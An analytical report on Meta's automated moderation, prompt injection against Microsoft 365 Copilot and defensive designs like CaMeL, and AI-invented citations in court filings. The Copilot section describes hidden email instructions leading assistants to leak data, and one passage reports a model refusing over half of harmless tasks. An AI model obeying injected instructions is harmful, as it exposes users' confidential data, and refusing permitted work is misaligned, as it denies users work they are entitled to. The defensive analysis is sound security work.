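These classifiers are much simpler than the language models that companies now use. In early 2025, Meta reported that language models trained on its rules were beginning to outperform human reviewers in some policy areas. Meta was also using them to take posts out of reviewers' queues when it was highly confident that the posts were harmless. By mid-2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), language models had helped reduce the share of Facebook views that contained nudity or sexual activity from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%.

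None of these results concerns dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, published in October 2026, still cites the older studies by Sap and Davidson as evidence that moderation penalises African American English. A newer model may interpret the dialect much more accurately, but it could also have learned the old labellers' judgements from its training data. A platform could check by testing the model on tweets in both dialects that speakers of each dialect have judged harmless. It could also add a note about dialect to the model's instructions, as Sap and colleagues did for human labellers, and measure whether the decisions change.

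### One model, two thresholds

A company can also reduce wrongful removals without changing the model by raising the threshold, which is the score above which it removes a post. In a hypothetical example, a classifier scores a million posts, of which 1,000 break the rules.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Violating posts flagged | 900 | 600 |
| Violating posts missed | 100 | 400 |
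| Harmless posts flagged | 5,000 | 500 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 15% | 55% |

The higher threshold avoids removing 4,500 harmless posts but leaves 300 more violating posts online. Most of the people who benefit are ordinary posters, while the additional violating posts harm the people they attack or upset.

Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how bad each error is. If m is the harm from missing a violating post and w is the harm from removing a harmless one, the higher threshold does less harm overall when

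300m < 4,500w

or, dividing both sides by 300, when m < 15w. For a rude joke, that condition probably holds. For a death threat, many people would accept 15 wrongful removals to catch one more. A company therefore has good reason to use different thresholds for different rules.

Raising the threshold reduces wrongful removals but does not distribute them more fairly. Suppose that a tenth of the posts are in African American English and that the classifier wrongly flags them at twice the rate of other posts. At the low threshold, about 909 of the 5,000 wrongful flags fall on those posts. If the ratio stays the same at the high threshold, about 91 of the 500 wrongful flags do. In both cases, posts in the dialect account for 18% of the errors but only 10% of all posts. Correcting the labels addresses this disparity.

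The company also has to decide what to do with the 4,800 posts that score between the two thresholds. Only 300 of them, or one in 16, break the rules. At 30 seconds a post, human reviewers would need 40 hours to check them all. The company could instead wait for users to report the bad ones, which is roughly what Meta chose to do for less serious violations.

### Meta's change in January 2025

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would keep searching automatically for illegal content and severe violations, but rely more on user reports for less severe ones. It also raised the thresholds of its automated systems, required several layers of review before some removals, and switched off error-prone systems while it worked on them. The change was partly a model fix, because Meta gave other classifiers additional signals to improve their accuracy. It continued to automatically hide some less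 severe content, including bullying, from teenagers.

Meta loosened its rules on hate speech at about the same time, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Because Meta made these changes together, its published results cannot show how much each one contributed.

Meta reported that mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that they had fallen by more than 75% by August. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures for precision, the share of removals that were correct. Precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026, Meta put it at about 91% on Facebook and about 92% on Instagram.

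These figures seem hard to reconcile, because an error rate of about 9% is only a little better than the 10% to 20% that Meta estimated for December 2024. The 75% fall covers only the United States, which may explain part of the difference. Meta also removed less content, according to Engadget, and fewer removals mean fewer mistakes even if Meta's judgement hardly improves.

A hypothetical company that removes a million posts with 85% precision makes 150,000 mistakes. If it instead removes 400,000 posts with 91% precision, it makes 36,000 mistakes, which is 76% fewer, but its correct removals also fall from 850,000 to 364,000. Meta has not published enough to show how much of its own reduction in mistakes came from removing fewer posts.

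Precision has other limits. Meta estimates it by having two people label each post in a sample of removed posts, with a third deciding when they disagree (*Precision*, 2025). If reviewers mistake a harmless post in African American English for a violation, they will count its removal as correct. The worldwide average can also hide a high error rate for one language or group, and short failures barely affect it. In late 2025 a bug more than doubled wrongful removals for what Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls a very brief period.

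### What stayed online

Precision doesn't count the violating posts that a platform misses. For those, Meta publishes prevalence, the share of all views that are of violating content. The table gives Meta's prevalence figures for violent and graphic content on Facebook, with the company's explanation of each change.

| Period | Share of views | Meta's explanation |
|---|---:|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | Before the change |
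| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the people who label samples |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The figure roughly tripled in a year and a half, from six or seven views per 10,000 to about 20. Some of the increase may come from the new labelling procedures or from events in the news. But Meta attributed an increase in the spring of 2025 directly to its efforts to reduce mistakes, and said it had since taken steps to limit the increase. The figure fell at the end of 2025, after adjustments to automatic detection, which also suggests that enforcement affects it.

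Harassment changed less. Its prevalence on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2022* (Bickert, 2022) had reported a slightly higher prevalence, 0.08–0.09%, three years earlier. Prevalence rose again in the third quarter of 2025, which Meta said was largely because of the new labelling procedures. Meta has mentioned no notable change in its summaries since then.

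Prevalence misses much of the harassment that the new policy affects. According to the bullying section of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, it includes only cases that a reviewer can recognise without a deeper understanding of context. A message that is cruel only because of something that happened at school would not count. SMEX, a digital rights group, also objects that Meta changed how it assesses violations such as hate speech, so a steady figure may not mean that users see the same amount of abuse as before.

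Outside groups describe a much larger increase. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (eNCA, 2026) reports that a watchdog found that violent threats against American lawmakers on Facebook, including explicit calls for murder, had also risen sharply. The two articles appeared within a day of each other and may cover the same research, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

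A rise in murder threats would be surprising if the policy worked as Meta described, because Meta's systems were still supposed to look for such severe violations. Higher thresholds could have let more threats through, but political anger could also have produced more of them, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the two. Meta rejects a similar claim that its policy fuelled antisemitic content (The Jerusalem Post, *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*).

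Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, has criticised it for leaving harmful content online. *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* describes a deepfake of a British local politician that Meta had decided to leave up. The Board found that the video contained hate speech against refugees and overturned the decision. One case is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that the company must judge posts correctly as well as find them, because user reports achieve nothing if it misjudges the reported post.

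### Asking people to reconsider

*Reconsidering Tweets* (2021) describes a randomised experiment in which Twitter, now called X, tested a fix that works before a post appears. When some users were about to post a tweet that a classifier had judged offensive, they saw a prompt to reconsider it. They cancelled 9% of these tweets, revised 22% and posted roughly 69% unchanged. Only 37% of the revisions were less offensive than the original, so about eight in every 100 prompts led to a milder tweet.

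People in the group with prompts posted 6% fewer offensive tweets overall. The share of offensive replies to tweets that could trigger a prompt also fell by 6%. These effects are small, but random assignment makes them more trustworthy than the before-and-after comparisons of Meta's change. No replication appears to have been published, so it is unclear whether the effects would last or carry over to another platform.

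The prompt depends on the same kind of classifier as removal, with the same possible bias, but each mistake does less harm. In the threshold example, a platform could show a prompt for all 5,900 posts above the low threshold. If people reacted as they did on Twitter, they would cancel 81 of the 900 violating posts and tone down about 73. The other 746 would be no less offensive, so the platform would still need to remove the worst of them.

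Some of the 5,000 people with harmless posts would also cancel them. At the same 9% rate, that would be 450 posts, though the number might be lower because many people would see that the prompt was wrong. If the classifier misreads African American English, people who speak it would see more of these prompts than others. Each prompt takes only a moment to dismiss, but repeatedly seeing their ordinary speech labeled offensive may drive some of them off the platform.

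### Who bears the cost

Losing an account by mistake is much worse for a user than losing one comment. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that Meta's AI has deleted Facebook and Instagram accounts in error, and that users can often appeal only through more AI. Meta calculates its precision figure per piece of content, so the figure does not show how often accounts are deleted by mistake. Meta says the Oversight Board has agreed to review how the company disables accounts.

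On the Board's recommendation, Meta also lets people clear a first strike for a less severe violation by completing a short course on the rules. Meta reports that the programme removed more than two million strikes in three months of 2025. Nearly half of the people who answered a question about their violation said they had not known the rule. Explaining the rules earlier might therefore prevent some violations without changing the model, although people may also claim ignorance to excuse themselves.

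When a platform relies on user reports, the targets of abuse do part of the work, and they have to read a post before they can report it. Abuse in a group whose members all approve of it may never be reported. A drop in reports is also hard to interpret. Social Media Today describes European figures in which reports of bullying and harassment on Facebook fell by about 30% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Bullying may have declined, or people may have stopped bothering to report it.

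Human reviewers have less work when fewer posts reach them, and some lose their jobs. Meta's moderation staff for the European Union fell from about 7,700 to 5,900 between March and September 2026, which Social Media Today suggests may be part of a broader move towards AI. The remaining work can also be more distressing. In the threshold example, real abuse would make up 55% of the flagged posts a reviewer sees at the high threshold, compared with 15% at the low one.

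Raising the threshold costs the platform almost nothing and reduces its spending on reviewers. Correcting labels means paying people who know the dialect to reread thousands of posts, then retraining and testing the classifier. The platform therefore has a reason to raise the threshold instead, even where better labels would reduce wrongful removals and leave less extra abuse online than a higher threshold would.

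## Office assistants that read company mail and files

An office assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions by searching an employee's mail, chats and shared files. It can reveal confidential information in two ways. It may show an employee a file that loose permissions had already left open to them, which the company can fix by tightening the permissions. It may also follow instructions hidden in an outsider's message (a prompt injection). Employees can do very little about that, so the defence has to come from the model or the software around it.

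### Files that were already open

Copilot had 15 million paid seats in early 2026, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). It gives each employee access only to their own data, but heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* points out that this can include sensitive content. Suppose someone shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company years ago and forgot about it, and nobody found it because nobody knew where to look. An employee who asks Copilot what the managers earn might now get an answer in seconds. The error would be in the spreadsheet's permissions, which Copilot applied correctly.

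Retraining can't solve this because the right answer depends on who is asking. The payroll manager should see the salary spreadsheet and a trainee should not, even if both type the same question. A model trained to refuse all questions about salaries would refuse the payroll manager too, which is a form of over-invariance. File permissions also change whenever someone joins, leaves or changes jobs, so software has to check each request against an up-to-date record outside the model.

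Microsoft therefore tells customers to put their own files in order, mainly in three ways:

- They can review who has access to shared sites and remove people who no longer need it.
- They can put sensitivity labels such as "Confidential" on mail and documents, and set a data loss prevention policy that keeps labelled items out of Copilot.
- They can use a setting called Restricted Content Discovery to remove whole sites from Copilot's view.

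Reviewing permissions deals with the cause, but it takes the most work. If a company has 3,000 shared sites and each review takes 20 minutes (both made-up figures), the first round takes 1,000 hours, and new sharing soon requires another round. Labels are less work, but they often depend on people remembering to apply them, and the policy doesn't protect an unlabelled confidential file. Restricted Content Discovery comes with a Copilot licence and can cover a whole site at once. But it also stops Copilot from using the site to help people who are entitled to see it, and it leaves the files open to anyone who finds them another way.

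### Labels that failed

A company could follow all of this advice and still find labelled mail in Copilot's answers. On 21 January 2026, customers began reporting that Copilot Chat was using confidential emails despite a policy that should have blocked them. In an advisory of 3 February, Microsoft blamed a fault in its code that affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February and expected to finish by the 24th. Office365ITPros asked whether the fault had always existed or came with a later change, so it may be older than the first reports.

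Microsoft said in a statement carried by the radio station WFMD that the affected emails were written by the users themselves and stored in their own folders. Copilot was therefore summarising people's own mail for them, not showing it to colleagues. But companies set these policies to keep certain text away from the AI altogether, and the policies failed for two folders for at least several weeks.

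The customers had done their part and only Microsoft could repair the code, but they could still test it. After the fix, Office365ITPros sent a message labelled confidential about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content. A company could put a decoy like this in every mail folder and ask Copilot about it once a week. This would take minutes and would probably have exposed the fault. Office365ITPros also notes that Sent Items would have been easy for Microsoft to check before release.

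### The EchoLeak flaw

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security discovered a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which they called EchoLeak. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that an attacker only had to send an employee an email with hidden instructions. Copilot could then follow them and expose sensitive information from the mail, spreadsheets and chats it could reach. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports a severity score of 9.3, which counts as critical. Microsoft said nobody had used the flaw in a real attack.

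Customers could not have prevented this attack by being more careful. Companies train employees not to click on suspicious links, but this attack needed no click. Customers also could not repair Copilot themselves, because it is an online service that Microsoft runs. Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw, first attempting a fix in April and then finding related problems in May. It announced that "no customer action is required". Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* and *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* describe two more Copilot flaws that could disclose information, and customers did not have to do anything to fix either one.

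Adir Gruss, a founder of Aim Security, told Goldman the basic problem is that agents use trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". He said developers could train models to tell instructions from data, or build controls into the application around the model. Automated checks of an agent's actions, like those in Claude Code, are one such control, but they rely on another model's judgement. A stricter approach keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do.

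### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Google DeepMind published a design of this kind, called CaMeL, in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it would handle a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, finds the address and sends the reminder.
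2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software rather than AI, runs the program. It fetches the email without showing it to the planning model.
3. A second model reads the email and returns an address. This model is quarantined, meaning that it has no tools and can't send, delete or look up anything.
4. The interpreter tags the address to record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before the reminder goes out, a fixed rule checks the tags and the address. If the user's rules count the address as trusted, the interpreter sends the message. If not, it can ask the user.

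Suppose the email also contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't forward anything. The instruction could still make the quarantined model return the stranger's address instead of Bob's. Willison proposed the two-model arrangement in 2023, but his version lacked the tags and rules that deal with this second danger.

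The tags stay with the data as the program uses it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, an extension of CaMeL, rank sources by how far the system trusts them. Each new value gets the rank of the least trusted value used to make it:

T(y) = max(T(x₁), …, T(xₙ))

Here y is the new value, x₁ to xₙ are the values that went into it, and a higher T means less trust. A message that combines the user's words with one line from a stranger's email therefore counts as untrusted.

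An ordinary assistant's plan depends on both the user's request and whatever the assistant reads. In CaMeL, the plan depends only on the request, which guarantees that nothing in an email can add a step to it. Training can only approximate this guarantee. But the plan also can't adapt when something the assistant reads should change it. If a user asks the assistant to do whatever the boss's latest email says, the planning model has no access to those instructions.

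### What CaMeL costs in finished tasks

CaMeL blocks nearly all attacks in published tests but leaves many ordinary tasks unfinished. Researchers often measure both with AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks with planted attacks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks (30%). *Kairos* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed fewer than half of the harmless tasks. An undefended agent completed 82.7% of them, but 47.0% of attacks against it succeeded.

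Both papers present rival defences, so their researchers had little reason to make CaMeL perform well. *MetaPermit* (2026), which also proposes a rival, helps explain the low scores. In its tests, 5,581 attacked runs were secure but did not finish the user's task, and 4,706 of these contained at most two actions. Much of the apparent protection came from the assistant failing to work, often because the planning model did not produce a complete program in the form CaMeL needs.

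CaMeL should therefore reduce success rates less for models that plan better, and there is some evidence that it does. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models in teams of agents. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on the original CaMeL. On a set of professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

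On a version of AgentDojo adapted for teams, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The remaining attacks worked because one agent passed untrusted text to another, which treated it as an instruction from its user. When the researchers made the agents send instructions and data separately, no attack succeeded. This change lowered average performance on the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points.

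The design suits some assistants better than others. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted it for assistants that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for every window or pop-up that might appear. Its plans contained about 41 tool calls on average, compared with about five in AgentDojo. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still deceive the model that reads the screen and so influence which of the prepared steps the system takes.

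Someone also has to write and maintain CaMeL's rules. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and still finds such policies difficult. If the rules are too strict, the system will keep asking for approval, which can cause alert fatigue. CaMeL checks each rule only when a step is about to run, so a long task can fail at the end. The extension by Nikolaou and colleagues avoids wasted work by checking the whole plan against some of the rules before the task starts, but it can reject some safe plans.

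### Six designs and what they give up

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) places CaMeL among six ways to build a safer assistant. All six follow the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger a harmful action once the assistant has read it. The losses in the table come partly from the paper's case studies and partly from the designs.

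| Design | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Any request that the developers did not foresee |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading untrusted data | Tasks in which the next step depends on what the last one found |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that can't be split up this way, such as comparing the arguments in two reports |
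| Dual LLM | A planning model handles text that it can't see, and a quarantined model reads it | Plans that depend on understanding the text |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program in advance, as in CaMeL | Tasks whose steps the model can't work out in advance |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's original message before the model writes its reply | Replies that depend on details in that message |

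Some of these designs also give only partial protection. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss, the "plan, then execute" design fixes the actions and the recipient. A malicious calendar entry can still change the email's text, though it can't add another recipient.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language models are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees, so they suggest building assistants for narrower purposes. Mail and calendar assistants should lose relatively little usefulness this way, though assistants with broader jobs would lose more. The right sequence of actions for a mail or calendar task seldom depends on what a stranger has written. To tell regular collaborators about a holiday, for example, the assistant needs to look up their names but doesn't need to take instructions from their emails.

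### Training models to resist

Developers can also train a model to treat instructions in an email as text to read rather than orders to follow. Trajectory Labs tested the results of such training in a July 2026 study commissioned by Anthropic, running 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against coding agents. Without extra safeguards, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against three of Anthropic's latest models, compared with 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

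With each company's automated check switched on, no attacks succeeded against the Claude models and 5.83% succeeded against Sol. The attack success rate was lower for the Claude models without their check than for Sol with one, so in this test the choice of model mattered more than the check.

The attacks were tuned on Claude Opus 4.7, an older Anthropic model that is not in the results, whereas a real attacker can tune an attack on the actual target. It is unclear which company benefited from the use of Opus 4.7. Attacks tuned on one Claude model might work better on its successors, but Anthropic may also have trained those successors to resist attacks that had worked on Opus 4.7.

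The test has other limits. Anthropic paid for it and benefits from the result. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, so the test left out safeguards built into the companies' browser products. It also compared models from two companies rather than the same model before and after training, so it can't show how much of the gap came from training. Both companies have released newer models since.

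Test results can depend heavily on the choice of attacks. In the AgentDojo-based test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 but never in 949 attempts against GPT-5.5. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model from the same company, failed almost a fifth of the time in the Trajectory Labs test. Attackers have beaten many published defences by adapting to them, so a perfect score on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of safety.

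A cautious model can also turn down legitimate work. In the same AgentDojo-based test, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks when no attack was present. The researchers suspect that it associated the test environment with attacks. If so, it might refuse much less often in a real office. A company should still measure refusals on its own tasks before it chooses a model for its resistance to attacks.

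Even a very low success rate may be too high, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

At the Claude models' rate of q = 0.0009, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. This estimate is rough because real attempts are not independent, and a model that resists a message once will probably resist it again. Still, it shows why Willison calls 99% a failing grade in application security. Under CaMeL's fixed rules, by contrast, repeating an attack does not make a forbidden action more likely to pass.

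A company that subscribes to Copilot cannot retrain the model or rebuild the software around it, but it can limit what the assistant can reach. If 200 employees can open a confidential folder through Copilot, a successful attack on any of their accounts could expose it. If a permission review cuts that number to ten, an attacker has far fewer useful targets. The review also stops Copilot from showing the folder to the other 190 employees.

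## Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers who use AI to write court filings sometimes cite cases that do not exist. Courts have responded by requiring whoever signs a filing to check it. This rule makes clear who is responsible, but it has not stopped the errors. Courts around the world still dealt with more than 100 cases involving invented citations a month in the first nine months of 2026.

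### A duty to check

The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two New York lawyers filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up. LawNext's *Court imposes sanctions on lawyers who filed bogus cases* (2023) reports that Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000. They also had to write to each judge the brief had falsely named as the author of an opinion. Castel saw nothing "inherently improper" in using AI, but wrote that existing rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role".

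A footnote to Castel's order in *Mata v Avianca* shows how easily a fake case can spread. The lawyers defending the firm accidentally listed three of the fake cases as authorities in their own brief, then caught and corrected the mistake themselves.

Professional guidance has kept lawyers responsible for checking AI output. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 tells managers to set clear policies on AI, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. The opinion also says that the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, so each firm has to decide how much is enough.

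In England, a judge found five fictitious cases in a claim against the London Borough of Haringey. The solicitors called them "minor citation errors". New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025) reports that the judge could not establish whether AI was to blame, but referred the legal team to their regulators and ordered them to pay wasted costs.

In the High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), two senior judges then considered that case together with another involving invented citations. They decided against contempt proceedings. But they said that the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure everyone understands their duties, according to New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025). In future cases, courts can be expected to ask whether the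 heads of firms and chambers have taken such measures.

### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began a public database of these cases in April 2025. It listed 129 cases that spring (The Decoder, *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*), 712 by December (Ochsner, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

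The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He largely credits better AI models and tools. If he is right, improving the technology reduced new cases after three years of warnings and fines had failed to.

The recent figures will probably rise, though, because some cases enter the database late. The 2026 cases add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 from earlier years. That is 232 more than the database held in December 2025. Ochsner reports five or six new cases a day, so the rest of that December could account for at most about 190 of them, and Charlotin must have found the others later. The database also records court decisions, which can come many months after the filing.

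The long rise before 2026 is just as hard to interpret. More people were using AI, but judges and opposing lawyers had also learned to look for its mistakes. Charlotin notes that the database does not cover all fake citations or all use of AI in court. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* estimates one documented case for every 41,000 US court cases since January 2023. Clio, which sells software to lawyers, acknowledges that the estimate includes only errors somebody caught. Many of those court cases may also have involved no AI, so the figure is a poor measure of how often AI-assisted filings contain errors.

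Most of the people caught are not lawyers. In October 2026, Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries in the database, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) separately lists 100 confirmed, suspected or disputed British cases, of which 64% involved people without a lawyer and 18% involved lawyers. Lee warns that these shares do not show which group makes more mistakes.

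### Why lawyers don't check

Checking takes time, and the penalty for not checking is often small. Suppose that a brief cites 30 cases, a lawyer needs ten minutes to check each one, and an hour of the lawyer's time costs $300. These figures are made up, but on them a full check would take five hours and cost $1,500. If each citation has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that the brief contains at least one error is

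1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

Vaquill found that when courts ordered US lawyers to pay, the median amount was $3,000. Even if courts caught every error, a lawyer who skipped the check would expect to lose only about $780, so the money alone is a weak reason to check. Damage to a lawyer's reputation or licence is a stronger one, but Vaquill found a professional sanction in only 116 of the 587 entries.

Deadlines make the problem worse. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute. The judge found that he and two other lawyers had broken professional rules, but fined only the other two.

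When several people work on a brief, each may assume that someone else has checked it. In the patent case *Lexos v. Overstock*, the US District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five of one side's lawyers had violated the rules by signing filings that contained fabricated or misrepresented authorities, which none of them had adequately checked.

Expertise in AI doesn't guarantee that a lawyer will check citations either. Richard Rollo chaired the AI subcommittee at the Delaware law firm Richards, Layton & Finger. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes how Rollo used an AI search tool that the firm was testing to help draft a brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*. He left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief in January 2026 without checking them himself. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200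 employees had completed training in AI ethics.

Public officials make the same mistake. Brinsa also describes a federal prosecutor who filed fabricated quotations and then said he had filed a draft by mistake, without disclosing that he had used AI. In October 2025, a US senator released letters from two federal judges explaining faulty orders they had withdrawn. An intern had used ChatGPT to help with one, and a law clerk had used Perplexity for the other.

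*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) suggests that people who represent themselves may get more false answers than lawyers do, because they describe their problem in everyday language or start from a popular misconception, which the AI may accept. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure it. People without legal training may also struggle to tell what a judgment decided, even after looking it up, so an instruction to check every citation is hard for them to follow, however willing they are.

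### Legal research tools

Companies that sell legal research tools have tried to fix the product instead. Their main method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a legal database and a language model writes an answer using the documents found. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these tools on just over 200 legal questions in the spring of 2024. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or lacked the citations it needed.

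| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a database. But Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and their answers were not significantly more trustworthy. When Ask Practical Law AI gave a full answer, it hallucinated nearly half the time.

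The links usually led to real cases, so LexisNexis's claim was true in a narrow sense. But the software could retrieve the wrong case, or the model could misread the right one. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it cited a real case by a different judge. In another answer, Westlaw's tool described a Supreme Court decision as holding the opposite of what it held.

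Westlaw's tool also sometimes relied on an overruled case without citing it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software was designed to suppress citations to such cases. If so, the answer would still rest on bad law, and a reader would have no citation to check.

These products have changed since 2024, and nobody appears to have published comparable error rates for the current versions. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. These results fit poorly with Charlotin's explanation of the recent decline, but GPT-5.1 is no longer current, and a model connected to a legal database may do better than one without.

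Specialist legal tools still cause problems in court. In *United States v. Farris* in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. Vaquill quotes the appeals court's warning that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". *Commit or Abstain?* describes a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

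### Real cases that say something else

Software can easily check whether a case exists by extracting the citation, looking it up in a database and comparing the name, court and date. It can also search the judgment for the brief's quotations. Checking whether the case supports the argument is much harder.

| Error in the brief | Look up the case | Search for the quotation | Read the case |
|---|---|---|---|
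| The case does not exist | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it |
| The case is real but the quotation is invented | Misses it | Finds it | Finds it |
| The case is real but the brief misdescribes it | Misses it | Misses it | Should find it |

The correction in *Leiske* made the error harder to detect. Rollo filed a new version the day after opposing counsel pointed out invented quotations. Judge Will (2026) explains in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* that Rollo removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions. A search for invented quotations would therefore no longer have found the problem. For example, the new brief still cited one real case for a principle about the financial interests of company managers, although that case was about spending company funds for personal benefit.

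Misdescribed cases may make up a growing share of the errors. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court that observed in February that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) likewise found that Westlaw's and LexisNexis's AI tools often cited real cases that did not support the stated principle. Charlotin's count may therefore be falling partly because these errors are harder to catch.

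A language model could compare each claim with the case it cites, but it would need more information than the judgment contains, because a claim can summarize a case correctly even if the case has since been overruled. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) points out that support also depends on the date, the jurisdiction and the stage of the proceedings.

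### Checks before filing

Lawyers can already buy automatic citation checks. Charlotin offers one called Pelaikan, which checks three documents a month for free and more on paid plans, according to TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). He doesn't appear to have published figures on how many errors it catches or how often it raises false alarms. A lookup costs so little that it is worth running on every brief, as long as lawyers don't treat a pass as proof that the citations are right.

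After a court caught it filing inaccurate quotations, one American firm began requiring a PDF of the source judgment for every quotation (Langham, 2026). The rule still depends on people following it, but a missing PDF is easier to notice than a skipped check, which leaves no trace. The rule also makes someone open the judgment, though they may not read it.

Courts could use software to look up the citations in each filing and return any brief with a citation that matches nothing. This would also cover people without lawyers, who account for most known cases of invented citations. The software would wrongly flag some citations that contain typing errors or refer to very recent judgments, so filers would need a chance to explain. No court appears to have published results from such a system.

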